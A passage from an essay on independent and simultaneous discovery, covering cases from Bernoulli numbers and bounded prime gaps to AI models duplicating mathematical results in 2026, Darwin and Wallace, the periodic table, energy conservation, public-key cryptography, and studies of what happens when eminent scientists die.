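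Some duplicated results are surprisingly specific. Takakazu Seki and Jacob Bernoulli both discovered the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appear in the formula for adding up powers, such as 1³ + 2³ + … + *n*³. Seki's account was published posthumously in Japan in 1712, and Bernoulli's was published posthumously in Switzerland in 1713. The scholars Silke Wimmer-Zagier and Don Zagier examined possible contacts between the two mathematical cultures and concluded that the discoveries were independent. They also thought the numbers too specific to follow from any general trend in science. However, Seki and Bernoulli wanted the same formula, and working on a problem with one right answer may have been enough to lead them to the same numbers.

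### Ideas that open a problem to several people

Whitty explains some simultaneous proofs by an "unlocking idea", which puts a result within reach of several people at once. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed how the distribution of the primes depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Whitty thinks this made the two proofs of 1896 inevitable, although they came 37 years later. Riemann's paper also contained a more precise claim about those zeros, the Riemann hypothesis. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, dates its proof to November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found one with the company's AI model Claude. By Liu's date, the hypothesis took 167 years to prove, so an idea that makes one theorem accessible to several people may not do the same for another theorem from the same paper.

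The van der Waerden conjecture of 1926 is about square tables of non-negative numbers in which every row and column adds up to 1. The *permanent* of a table is the sum of all the products formed by choosing one entry from each row and column. For a two-by-two table with *a* and 1 − *a* in the first row and 1 − *a* and *a* in the second, it is

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²,

which is smallest, at 1/2, when every entry is 1/2. Van der Waerden conjectured that equal entries always give the smallest permanent, which for *n* rows is *n*!/*n*^*n*. Marvin Marcus and Morris Newman proved a weaker result about twenty years before Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman each proved the full conjecture around 1980.

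According to Whitty, both proofs used the Alexandrov–Fenchel inequality, a geometric result that was itself a simultaneous discovery in 1936 and 1937. The inequality had been available for more than forty years, so its existence can't explain why two people succeeded at about the same time. Some later influence may have led both of them to it, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

### Maynard and Tao on the gaps between primes

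A case from 2013 shows how a statement and a proof can each have a different set of duplicates. Mathematicians wanted to show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım came close. Their method starts with *k* fixed numbers, *h*₁ to *h*ₖ, and counts how many of *n* + *h*₁, …, *n* + *h*ₖ are prime. Call that count *P*(*n*). The method then gives each *n* a weight *w*(*n*), which is never negative and tends to be large when those *k* numbers have few small factors, and adds up

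*w*(*n*) × (*P*(*n*) − 1)

over a long range of *n*. If the total is positive, *P*(*n*) must be at least 2 for some *n*, so two primes lie no further apart than the largest and smallest of the *h*'s. If this happens in ranges as far out as anyone likes, there are infinitely many such pairs.

Their weights made the total positive only if the primes were spread among certain sequences more evenly than anyone had proved. In spring 2013 Yitang Zhang proved enough of this evenness to obtain a gap of at most 70 million. James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate at Oxford, changed the weights instead. They had depended on the factors of the product of all *k* numbers, and he let them depend on the factors of each number separately, which gave him much more freedom to favour values of *n* with several primes. That November he obtained a gap of at most 600 without using Zhang's result.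 He also showed that three, four or any other number of primes occur infinitely often within a bounded distance.

Terence Tao, at the University of California, Los Angeles, had the same idea about the weights at about the same time. Maynard acknowledged in his paper that Tao had used a similar method, but with different calculations, and had obtained a slightly weaker bound for the larger groups of primes. Zhang and Maynard both proved the theorem on bounded gaps between primes by different methods, while Maynard and Tao independently developed similar methods. All three started from the work of 2005.

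Tao and Maynard worked together in Polymath, a series of open online collaborations, and Tao didn't publish his version as a rival paper. The group reduced the gap to 246. A search for pairs of similar papers would probably miss this duplicate, which is on record mainly because Maynard mentioned it. Without Maynard, mathematicians would presumably have learned the method from Tao within months.

### Methods that few people know

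Fowler's proof of Fiorini and Wilson's conjecture, which apparently had no duplicate, used a large theory for breaking complicated networks into simpler pieces. His supervisor, Robin Thomas, was a leading expert on it. Whitty describes the people who solve deep problems with this theory as a small and well-coordinated group. But anyone at the forefront of graph colouring could have posed the conjecture, since the subject was active and the four colour theorem had just been proved. One would expect the opposite if people always duplicated theorems more often than questions.

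Results that depend on difficult mathematics can still be duplicated. In 1987 Peter Kleidman published a 70-page classification theorem in group theory. Around 2003 at least three independent proofs appeared of a result about Moufang loops, which resemble groups but don't require multiplication to be associative. All three depended on Kleidman's theorem. Mathematicians could cite the theorem without repeating the 70 pages, while Fowler had to work inside his theory. The number of people who can use a method may therefore affect duplication more than how hard the method was to develop.

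Mathematicians can also overlook a theorem until they have a use for it. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott separately proved a theorem about permutation groups. Camille Jordan had published most of it in 1870, but Peter Cameron suggested that nobody had thought it worth pursuing until the classification of the finite simple groups made it useful.

These cases illustrate how duplication happens but can't show how common it is. The graph theorist Frank Harary, who recalled about a dozen examples, had the impression that independent discovery was probably the rule in his fast-growing field. Surveys such as Hagstrom's don't give the share of theorems with a second prover. Measuring that share would require sampling theorems without knowing which had duplicates, then searching for the duplicates.

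### AI systems and the Erdős problems

Erdős left more than a thousand unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a public website. "Open" on the site means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched for a published solution and found none. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site hadn't marked as solved. They add that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems with known answers.

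In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave all 700 open problems to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). People checked the promising answers and found 13 that correctly addressed the intended problem.

| What Aletheia did | Problems | Others also obtained the answer before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem, with no earlier solution known | 2 | 1 |
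| Solved part of it, with no earlier solution known | 2 | 0 |
| Solved it, but people then found an earlier solution | 4 | 2 |
| Recognised that a published solution existed | 5 | 2 |

Aletheia produced its own solutions to eight of the problems. Four of those problems had earlier solutions, and within about two months other people had also solved three of the eight. For problem 397, Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and two other AI systems, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, later found the same one. Someone then noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

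Half is far too high a rate for theorems in general. Feng and colleagues think that the problems were open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert could have solved nearly all of them. A 1981 paper had settled problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realising. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. These rediscoveries are poor evidence of competition, because the earlier mathematicians often weren't working on the problem.

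The number of new solutions is also uncertain. It fell from nine to four as Feng and colleagues searched the literature, and they suspect that people had already found some of the remaining four but didn't think them worth publishing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) draws a larger count from a public record up to June 2026. It lists 57 cases in which AI worked with little human involvement and nobody has found comparable earlier work, and 24 in which someone later found such work, though not necessarily an identical proof. About 30 percent therefore have a known counterpart, and further searching can only raise that share.

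It is hard to tell whether these rediscoveries were independent. Feng and colleagues checked the agent's reasoning for signs that it had copied a known solution, but the model might have learned one in training. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism".

First Proof, a February 2026 test, mostly avoided the problem. Eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research and withheld their own proofs. Experts judged that an internal OpenAI model had proved about five, and a majority of assessors accepted solutions to six from Aletheia, another AI system. AI could therefore duplicate about half of the unpublished proofs once someone had chosen and stated the lemmas.

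Scientific American reported that a nearly identical proof of the ninth lemma already existed, so at least one of the ten proofs that professional mathematicians thought were new had a close counterpart. Feng and colleagues consider such duplication very unusual in human mathematics. One case in ten is too little evidence to contradict them, but it suggests that a systematic check of human lemmas might find more duplicates than they expect.

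### Different groups, the same theorem

In July 2026 two groups used the same AI model to prove the same result in quantum cryptography. The problem was to encrypt a message so that an eavesdropper can't split it into two copies that both become readable once the key is known. The goal was an efficient scheme that was secure without extra assumptions. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted their proof on July 23 and that Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted his three hours and eighteen minutes later. Both papers prove the result for a single bit sent once.

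Neither group knew about the other, but Sahai and Ragavan had heard the problem at the same talk earlier that month. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how they worked. Ragavan directed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for two hours at a time and checked its progress in between. Ananth and Sahai ran the same model inside a system that makes it propose and criticise solutions. Both papers credit the model with the central idea. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, so his later success was probably due to the new model.

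The groups were independent in the usual sense, but much of their thinking came from one source. The encryption scheme also closely resembled one that Anne Broadbent and others had published earlier that year, and the new part was the proof that it was secure enough. The groups have discussed combining their papers, which would leave one publication for two discoveries. Similarly, according to *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026), researchers at Google and at the Chinese University of Hong Kong got in touch while both were working on a conjecture about how much a yes-or-no summary can reveal about noisy data, and wrote one paper together.

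OpenAI and Anthropic have also reached similar results with different models. Erdős had conjectured that *n* points in a plane form at most *n*^(1 + *o*(1)) pairs exactly one unit apart, where *o*(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this. Days later, Liu reports, Anthropic announced that its own model had independently disproved the conjecture, though with a slightly weaker result.

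On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic puzzles. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) treats the results as independent. The shared date isn't much evidence of independence, because companies choose when to announce results. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that OpenAI's computer-checked theorem is weaker than the one OpenAI announced. Whether the companies proved the same result could therefore depend on which of OpenAI's two theorems one compares with Anthropic's.

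Rumours make the timing even harder to interpret. Dor Minzer, at MIT, and two doctoral students had proved a result related to the unique games conjecture, a central problem about what kinds of puzzles are hard to solve even approximately. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that on September 11, 2026 Minzer heard that OpenAI might be about to publish a proof of the conjecture itself. The three posted their 95-page paper on September 14, and OpenAI released its stronger result on October 6. The rumour affected when the MIT group published, but the group had finished its proof months earlier, so the proof was still independent.

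According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said it began work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, after hearing that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had made a breakthrough on a related problem. OpenAI may have found its proof independently, but a rumour of others' work prompted the attempt, as it did with Galileo's telescope.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This may be an independent duplication of great practical importance, but the statement doesn't establish that. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They could have found the same flaw, two flaws in one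 algorithm, or flaws in different algorithms.

The discoveries match only when described broadly, for example as "a mathematical weakness in cryptography now in use". They are still some evidence that other capable laboratories could make similar discoveries. The companies evidently think so, since they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from doing the same work.

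### Do shared models cause duplicates?

If many mathematicians use the same model, they may solve the same problems more often, even if the model solves no more problems. Suppose two groups each give the same model the same hundred problems, and each run has a 30 percent chance of solving any one of them. If the runs are independent, at least one group will solve about 51 problems and both will solve about 9, so about 18 percent of the solved problems are duplicated. If the model instead always solves the same 30 problems and fails on the rest, the two groups together solve only 30, all of them duplicated. Real models will fall between these two cases.

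Researchers could measure how much using the same AI model increases duplication by running several models repeatedly on one list of problems. They would compare the overlap between two models' results with the overlap between two runs of a single model. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resolved 26 percent. If their successes were unrelated, GPT-5.5 would have resolved about 26 percent of the conjectures that Opus 4.8 did. If both resolved the easiest ones, the share would be about 87 percent.

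The quantum cryptography case is the best direct evidence so far that using the same model leads to duplicates, but the shared talk mattered as much there as the shared model. People also tend to give AI the same public problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 open problems from papers that used AI, and 14 of them are connected with Erdős. That concentration would produce duplicates even if everyone used a different model, as happened when two companies used different models on the unit distance problem.

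In 2014, Whitty expected computers to make simultaneous discovery rarer because he thought formal, machine-checked proofs would require large, coordinated teams, which would race each other instead of finding the same theorem by chance. Races between companies have since become common. But AI has also given individuals access to methods they once needed years to learn, which enlarges the small groups of specialists that Whitty thought kept duplicates rare. AI may also shorten the time in which a duplicate can occur, so fewer theorems could be published twice even if each became easier for someone else to prove.

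## New concepts and newly defined problems

Several famous concepts appear to be exceptions to the claim that people rarely reach the same concept independently. Darwin and Wallace both proposed natural selection, at least six people drew up a periodic system of the elements, three economists traced the value of goods to their marginal utility, and several logicians defined mechanical computation in the same year. Letters and papers survive from all these cases, so historians can check how much these people had in common.

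### Darwin and Wallace

Darwin thought that Wallace had reached the same idea as he had. In *To Charles Lyell 18 June 1858*, Darwin wrote that he "never saw a more striking coincidence", and that Wallace could not have written a better short abstract of Darwin's 1842 sketch. In *To Charles Lyell 25 June 1858*, he added that his own longer sketch of 1844 already contained everything in Wallace's paper. *Darwin and Wallace papers* quotes the introduction to their joint publication, which credits both men with "the very same ingenious theory".

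Darwin and Wallace both argued that animals have far more young than can survive, that the young vary, and that those with useful variations survive more often, until a new form replaces the old one. But Darwin compared nature with a breeder choosing which animals to mate, while Wallace thought domestic animals were a misleading guide to wild ones and didn't use the phrase "natural selection". Wallace also wrote mostly about varieties displacing other varieties, so he may have had in mind competition between groups as well as between individuals. Some scholars who have compared the two papers closely think they state the same theory in different words, but at least one denies that Wallace was a co-discoverer.

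Darwin had good reason to look for differences, so his first reaction is good evidence that the mechanism was the same, though he may have read his own theory into Wallace's paper. He also told Lyell that his planned book would keep its value, because all the labour lay in applying the theory. Wallace had duplicated the mechanism but not the evidence that Darwin had spent twenty years assembling.

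### Four definitions of computation

Church and Turing had a close rival in Emil Post, a logician in New York. In 1936 Post described a worker who follows a fixed list of instructions on a row of boxes. The worker can mark a box, erase a mark, move one box left or right, and check whether the current box has a mark. This is nearly Turing's machine with a person in place of the machinery. Church, who edited the journal that published Post's paper, added a note that Post had written it independently of Turing.

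Without Turing, logicians would still have had something very like his imaginary machine within the year. But Post's three-page paper didn't prove that any problem was unsolvable, and it lacked Turing's universal machine, a single machine that can imitate all the others.

According to *Effective computation by human and machine*, Church, Turing, Post and Church's student Stephen Kleene each published a different definition of computability in 1936, and logicians immediately proved that all four define the same functions. Such a proof is a much more exact test of whether two ideas are the same than anyone can apply to Darwin's and Wallace's theories.

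Even so, not everyone treated the definitions as interchangeable. *1936*, a note commemorating Turing and Post, recounts that Kurt Gödel refused to accept that either of two definitions captured what people mean by a mechanical procedure, although Church and Kleene had already proved the two equivalent. Turing's paper persuaded him. Szabo reports in *Human and Machine Computation* that Church, reviewing Turing in 1937, thought Turing's version made the link with the ordinary idea obvious at once. Four people defined the same set of functions, but Turing may have been the only one to give a convincing reason to believe it was the right set, since Post offered his version as a hypothesis that still needed testing.

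### Six periodic systems

Scerri (2015), in *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery*, counts six discoverers between 1862 and 1869.

| Discoverer | Main publications | What he had |
|---|---|---|
| Émile Béguyer de Chancourtois, a geologist | 1862 | Elements on a helix, with similar ones in vertical lines |
| John Newlands, a sugar chemist | 1863–1866 | Similar elements recurring every eighth place |
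| William Odling, an academic chemist | 1864 | A table of 57 elements |
| Gustavus Hinrichs, a Danish émigré in America | 1867 | Families of elements as the spokes of a wheel |
| Julius Lothar Meyer, an academic chemist | 1862–1870 | A table of 28 elements, later extended to 50 |
| Dmitri Mendeleev, an academic chemist | 1869–1871 | Tables with predictions of unknown elements |

All six put the elements in order of atomic weight and saw that similar properties recur. They differed over how often the properties recur and which elements belonged together. Mendeleev didn't accept that the six systems were equivalent, remarking in 1889 that de Chancourtois had not considered his own system a natural one. Historians often single out Mendeleev for predicting new elements, but Newlands had also predicted some, including one of weight 163 that turned out not to exist.

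Scerri regards the periodic system as perhaps the best-known simultaneous discovery, made by people who did not communicate with each other. He also says that Mendeleev, the last of the six discoverers, could have benefited from the work of the other five, so there may have been fewer than six independent discoveries. Still, the timing fits the view that discoveries come when the conditions for them are in place. Chemists had noticed numerical patterns among related elements since the 1820s, but they lacked consistent atomic weights until Stanislao Cannizzaro presented a set at a conference in Karlsruhe in 1860. The first periodic system appeared two years later, a new concept that organised data every chemist could look up.

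### Three names for marginal utility

In 1871 William Stanley Jevons in Manchester and Carl Menger in Vienna each published a book that explained the value of a good by the usefulness of the last unit a person consumes. Léon Walras, in Lausanne, did the same in 1874. For example, water is more useful than diamonds overall, but someone with plenty of water will pay very little for another glass.

Jevons called marginal utility the "final degree of utility" and Walras called it *rareté*. Other economists introduced the current term later, so a search for shared new words would miss one of the best-known multiple discoveries in economics. A search for shared equations would find Jevons and Walras but miss Menger, who avoided mathematics. Walras also wrote equations for all the markets in an economy at once, which neither of the others attempted. The historian William Jaffé argued in 1976 that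 economists had made the three look much more alike than they were.

A fourth discoverer, Hermann Gossen, had published the main result in 1854 in a book that almost nobody read, and Jevons learned of it only in 1878.

### Energy conservation: twelve discoverers or two?

Thomas Kuhn's 1959 essay on the conservation of energy is the most influential study of a conceptual multiple. Energy conservation is the principle that energy can change form, for example from motion into heat, but the total never changes. Kuhn named twelve pioneers. Four of them, Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz, announced a general principle with quantitative applications between 1842 and 1847. Another four showed only that heat and mechanical work are interchangeable, and calculated the conversion rate. The last four, who included Michael Faraday and the chemist Justus von Liebig, wrote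 of a single "force" that takes many forms and cannot be created or destroyed.

Kuhn thought that the twelve had said different things. Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, quotes him describing the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of elements that others soon combined into the theory. On this account, the discovery looks simultaneous because later scientists, who knew the finished principle, could recognise parts of it in earlier work.

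*Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019) reviews historians' replies to Kuhn, most of which go further than he did. Yehuda Elkana argued that the pioneers solved different problems, with the English group working on how efficiently one kind of power converts into another and the mostly German group on the source of animals' body heat. Kenneth Caneva found that Colding had no concept of energy or its conservation. Crosbie Smith denied that anyone had discovered a truth about nature, and treated energy physics as something William Thomson and other scientists in northern Britain constructed.

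Katzir adds that several supposed pioneers were trying to solve particular problems, not to find a general law. From the late 1810s, Augustin Fresnel, André-Marie Ampère and others assumed that "power" cannot come from nothing, and used that assumption to solve problems about light, electric currents and batteries. The assumption was enough for their purposes, so it is misleading to describe them as having nearly discovered the general law.

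The number of discoverers therefore depends on what one demands of them.

| What counts as the discovery | Who qualifies |
|---|---|
| Any essential part of the idea | All twelve |
| A general principle with quantitative applications | Mayer, Joule, Colding, Helmholtz |
| The same, reached in ignorance of the others | Mayer, Joule, Colding |
| The same, if Caneva is right about Colding | Mayer, Joule |

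Even the last two may not have been fully isolated. *Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, expands the list to twenty pioneers and finds that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. It also finds that Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had realised. Someone can know of a paper without taking the idea from it, so these findings weaken the case for independence but don't disprove it.

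To find out whom scientists of the time considered important, Kipnis counted the names they cited in 124 articles from 1845 to 1872. Joule appears in 74 of the articles. Faraday, Liebig and William Grove, all from Kuhn's last group, appear seven times in total. This is a fair test of influence, but Kuhn had said explicitly that he did not care whether his pioneers influenced anyone.

Sadi Carnot and James Joule independently estimated how much work heat can do. Carnot, who died in 1832, left notes estimating that the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius can lift a kilogram by 370 metres, but nobody published this figure until 1878. In 1845 Joule measured the same quantity by letting falling weights drive a paddle wheel in water. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, give his result in pounds and feet, which converts to about 488 metres. The modern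 value is 427, so each man was within about 15 percent of it. Historians can easily see that Carnot and Joule were estimating the same number, but Bowler and Morus doubt that the general principle of energy conservation is something anyone can discover, since its supposed discoverers described their findings so differently and adopted the word "energy" rather late.

### Was it the author's main point?

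Patinkin applied a stricter rule to Keynes's rivals, counting an idea as a duplicate only if it was the central message of their own work. In *On the Relation between Keynesian Economics and the “Stockholm School”*, Patinkin (1979) first defines what was distinctive about Keynes's *General Theory*, then looks for it in other people's work. Ohlin (1979), in *Keynesian Economics and the Stockholm School. A Comment on Don Patinkin’s Paper*, restates Patinkin's view that the book's real content was a theory of how an economy can be in equilibrium while people are out of work.

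The rule makes sense for judging who could have replaced whom, because someone who mentions an idea in passing may not have noticed that it matters, and is unlikely to develop it or persuade anyone else. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, described natural selection in 1831 in the appendix to a book about timber for warships. *Parallel Natural Selection Concepts*, from Darwin Then and Now, quotes Darwin's later concession that Matthew "clearly saw" the full force of the principle. Matthew would still fail Patinkin's test, while Wallace, who devoted a whole paper to the mechanism, would pass.

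But the test is too strict for judging how likely an idea was to occur to somebody. Matthew's appendix is good evidence that people could think of natural selection before Darwin published, whatever the rest of the book was about.

The test also makes concepts look less often duplicated than theorems, because mathematicians don't apply it to theorems. For example, they accepted the passing remark in a 1981 paper as an earlier solution to one of Erdős's problems.

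### Four proposed singletons

People who look for discoveries that nobody else was close to making often suggest Mendel's laws, Noether's theorem, general relativity and Shannon's information theory.

Mendel's laws are the weakest candidate, because three botanists rediscovered them in 1900, after 35 years. If independent discoveries had occurred at random, on average once every 35 years, the chance of three in any given year would be about four in a million. The publication dates were linked, since Correns rushed to publish after receiving de Vries's paper, but all three had been running experiments for years. The annual chance of discovery must have risen from very low in the 1870s to much higher by the 1890s, contrary to the assumption that it stays constant.

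The historian Robert Olby also questioned whether Mendel had the concept later biologists credit him with. Olby thought Mendel was studying how hybrids breed, and that the biologists of 1900 read a general theory of heredity into his results. If so, they duplicated Mendel's ratios but supplied much of the concept themselves.

Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that every continuous symmetry of a broad class of physical theories implies a conserved quantity. For instance, if the laws are the same today as tomorrow, energy is conserved. Others had already derived conservation laws from particular symmetries, as Gustav Herglotz did in 1911 for those of special relativity, but nobody else seems to have proved the general theorem independently at the time. Decades later, physicists who knew only simplified versions of the theorem published "generalisations" that were already in her paper. These rediscoveries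 were not fully independent, because the physicists had learned a good part of the answer from her work.

David Hilbert competed with Einstein to find the equations of general relativity, but he was working on Einstein's problem and did not discover the theory independently. He had heard Einstein lecture on the problem in the summer of 1915. Hilbert submitted a paper on the subject on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented his final equations for gravity, but the surviving printer's proofs suggest that Hilbert added the equations in their final form later.

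Physicists might also have reached the equations by another route. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli worked out equations for particles with different spins, and one case matched Einstein's equations for weak gravity. Others later extended the argument to the full theory, but they already knew the result, so it is hard to guess how long they would have taken without it. Nobody is known to have been close to Einstein's central idea, that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Of the four, this is the strongest candidate for a concept with only one discoverer.

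Claude Shannon's theory of 1948 divides in a similar way. One of its best-known results gives the greatest rate, *C*, at which a noisy channel can carry information:

*C* = *W* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

*W* is the range of frequencies available, *S* is the signal power and *N* is the noise power. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Norbert Wiener and William Tuller at MIT and Jacques Laplume in France published closely related formulas at about the same time, so the formula was a multiple.

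Shannon also proved that, at any transmission rate below *C*, a sender can make errors as rare as desired by encoding messages in long enough blocks. Engineers had generally assumed that fewer errors meant slower transmission. No one else is known to have proved this theorem or suspected that it was true.

These four are not a fair sample, because people proposed them precisely for having no rivals, so the partial duplicates among them are more significant. Other people independently reached Mendel's laws and Shannon's formula, and came close to Noether's theorem.

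### Who asks the question first?

A problem definition is harder to trace than a concept, because people usually publish a question together with an answer, or put it in a letter and forget about it.

A central question in computer science is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook's 1971 paper made this a recognised problem, but Gödel had asked something very close to it in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which became widely known only in the 1980s. In 1955 John Nash had written to the US National Security Agency about a related question, whether the effort of breaking a well-designed cipher must grow exponentially with the length of its key. The agency released his letters in 2012. Archivists keep the letters of people as famous as Gödel and Nash, but if someone less famous asked the same question, there is probably no record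 of it.

Public-key cryptography began with a question that several people asked independently. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to communicate secretly had to share a secret key beforehand. Researchers asked whether they could do without one, first in secret at the British intelligence agency GCHQ and then in American universities.

| Contribution | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether secrecy needs a shared key | James Ellis, 1970 | Ralph Merkle, 1974; Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, by 1976 |
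| A way to agree on a key in the open | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| Encryption based on multiplying large primes | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |

GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997, so for two decades the public contributions looked less duplicated than they were. Researchers outside GCHQ independently arrived at the question as well as both answers. They reached the question about four years after GCHQ did, the same gap as for the encryption method. Both groups had reason to ask it because, as computers and electronic communication spread, distributing secret keys to everyone who needed them was becoming expensive.

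Stating the problem also made solutions much easier to find. Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, devised his method within a day of hearing about Ellis's problem. Outside GCHQ, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman began looking for a method after they read Diffie and Hellman's paper, and found one within months. None of the four is known to have worked on the problem before someone else stated it.

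Stating a problem clearly can make duplicate solutions more common. In the Poisson model, if it raises the average number of solvers from 0.1 to 1, the share of solutions with more than one discoverer rises from 5 percent to 42 percent. The solvers then look easy to replace, but this may be because someone who is harder to replace stated the problem.

Hilbert played a similar part in the history of computation. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann publicised a problem about formal logic that Church and Turing both later settled, so losing either solution would have mattered less than losing the question. Post is a partial exception because he started from a related problem in Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's system of logic. By 1921 he had worked out much of his approach but had not published it.

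No one seems to have counted how often people independently pose the same question. Such a count would have to rely on notebooks, letters and rejected grant applications, because a published question usually stops others from posing it again.

### Fewer duplicates, or harder to recognise?

Duplicated concepts could seem rare largely because of how people decide what counts as a match. Suppose a concept has four parts, such as a mechanism, an analogy, a body of evidence and a name, and a rival has an independent 50 percent chance of arriving at each. The rival will match all four parts about 6 percent of the time and at least one part about 94 percent of the time. A theorem with a single statement would be matched 50 percent of the time, whether a match requires every part or just one. So concepts can look far more or far less duplicated than theorems, depending on the rule, even when rivals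 are equally close in both cases.

Some concepts can also be compared more exactly than others. Logicians could prove that four definitions of computation are equivalent. Concepts that refer to something in the world are harder to compare exactly, because two people may describe the same thing differently. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) proposes that someone has discovered a new kind of thing once they have observed it and correctly identified enough of its essential properties to distinguish it from other things. By that standard, Lavoisier's concept of oxygen was good enough, despite his false beliefs about it. Schindler finds that the physics Nobel Prizes of the past 53 years fit the basic idea that a discovery needs both an observation and a partly correct concept. Keynes's theory has no such object to observe, which may be why economists still disagree about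 who else had it.

Recognition is probably only part of the explanation. Natural selection, the periodic system and computability all answered questions that other people were already asking, whereas few physicists thought gravity needed a new theory when Einstein began looking for one in 1907. This fits the prediction that a concept has few duplicates when few people see the problem. But these are only a few cases, and public-key cryptography shows that a new question can occur to several people within a few years.

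The evidence suggests that people often reach the core of a new concept independently when it answers a recognised question, but rarely duplicate the whole of it, including the arguments and applications that made it influential. It is still unknown whether the core is duplicated less often than a theorem of similar importance. To find out, someone could sample concepts and theorems from old textbooks and search equally hard for independent versions of each, including in unpublished papers.

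## What happens when scientists die, leave or are cut off

Even a perfect count of duplicated concepts and theorems would only show what happened while all their discoverers were at work. Finding out how much longer a result would have taken without its discoverer would require removing that person and observing what followed. Something close to this occasionally happens when a scientist dies suddenly, a government dismisses some of its professors, or a war stops the delivery of journals, for reasons unrelated to how the research was going.

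Economists study these events by comparing people who lost someone with similar people who didn't. Suppose the colleagues of scientists who died went from 10 papers a year to 9, while the colleagues of similar scientists who lived went from 10 to 9.8. Without the deaths, the first group would presumably have fallen to 9.8 as well, so the deaths reduced its output by about 8 percent.

Studying what happens after scientists die, leave or are cut off comes closer to measuring replaceability than counting duplicates does. A published result discourages rivals from finishing the same work, but a scientist who has died publishes nothing more, so rivals can carry on. However, the studies count papers and citations, not particular results. After a death, a subfield could publish as many papers as before and still miss what the dead scientist would have found, or publish fewer and still get every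 important result on time.

Eminent scientists also tend to die after doing the work that made them eminent. If Darwin had died in 1870, biologists would have lost his later books, but his death would not have shown who else might have proposed natural selection.

### What coauthors lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. It followed 5,267 of their coauthors, all on the faculty of American medical schools, and matched most of them with coauthors of eminent scientists who lived. It weighted each paper by how often other papers cite its journal.

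By this measure the coauthors' output fell by 8.2 percent. It still fell by about 5 percent when papers written with the dead scientist were left out. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and output showed no sign of recovering.

Coauthors who had published with the star in the previous three years, and so were more likely to be in the middle of joint projects, didn't lose significantly more than the others. Those who had written ten or more papers with the star seem to have found new partners. Both findings are evidence against the idea that coauthors mainly missed the star's skills. Coauthors also didn't lose significantly more when the star had ties to the panels that award government grants, or was central in the network of eminent scientists, which is evidence against the idea that they mainly missed the star's influence.

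Similarity of topic mattered more. The estimates imply that output fell by about 17 percent among the quarter of coauthors whose research overlapped most with the star's, and by about 6 percent among the rest. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. This is reasonable but uncertain, because the difference is barely statistically significant and people who share a star's topic may also rely on the star for materials or technical advice.

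### Who takes over the field

Science as a whole may lose little when a star's coauthors publish less, if other people take over the star's topics. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested whether this happens, using 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and some after a long illness. For each of a scientist's recent papers, they used titles, abstracts and subject keywords to group the most similar papers by anyone into a small subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields, which averaged 76 papers each at the time of the death, with 31,142 subfields of scientists who lived.

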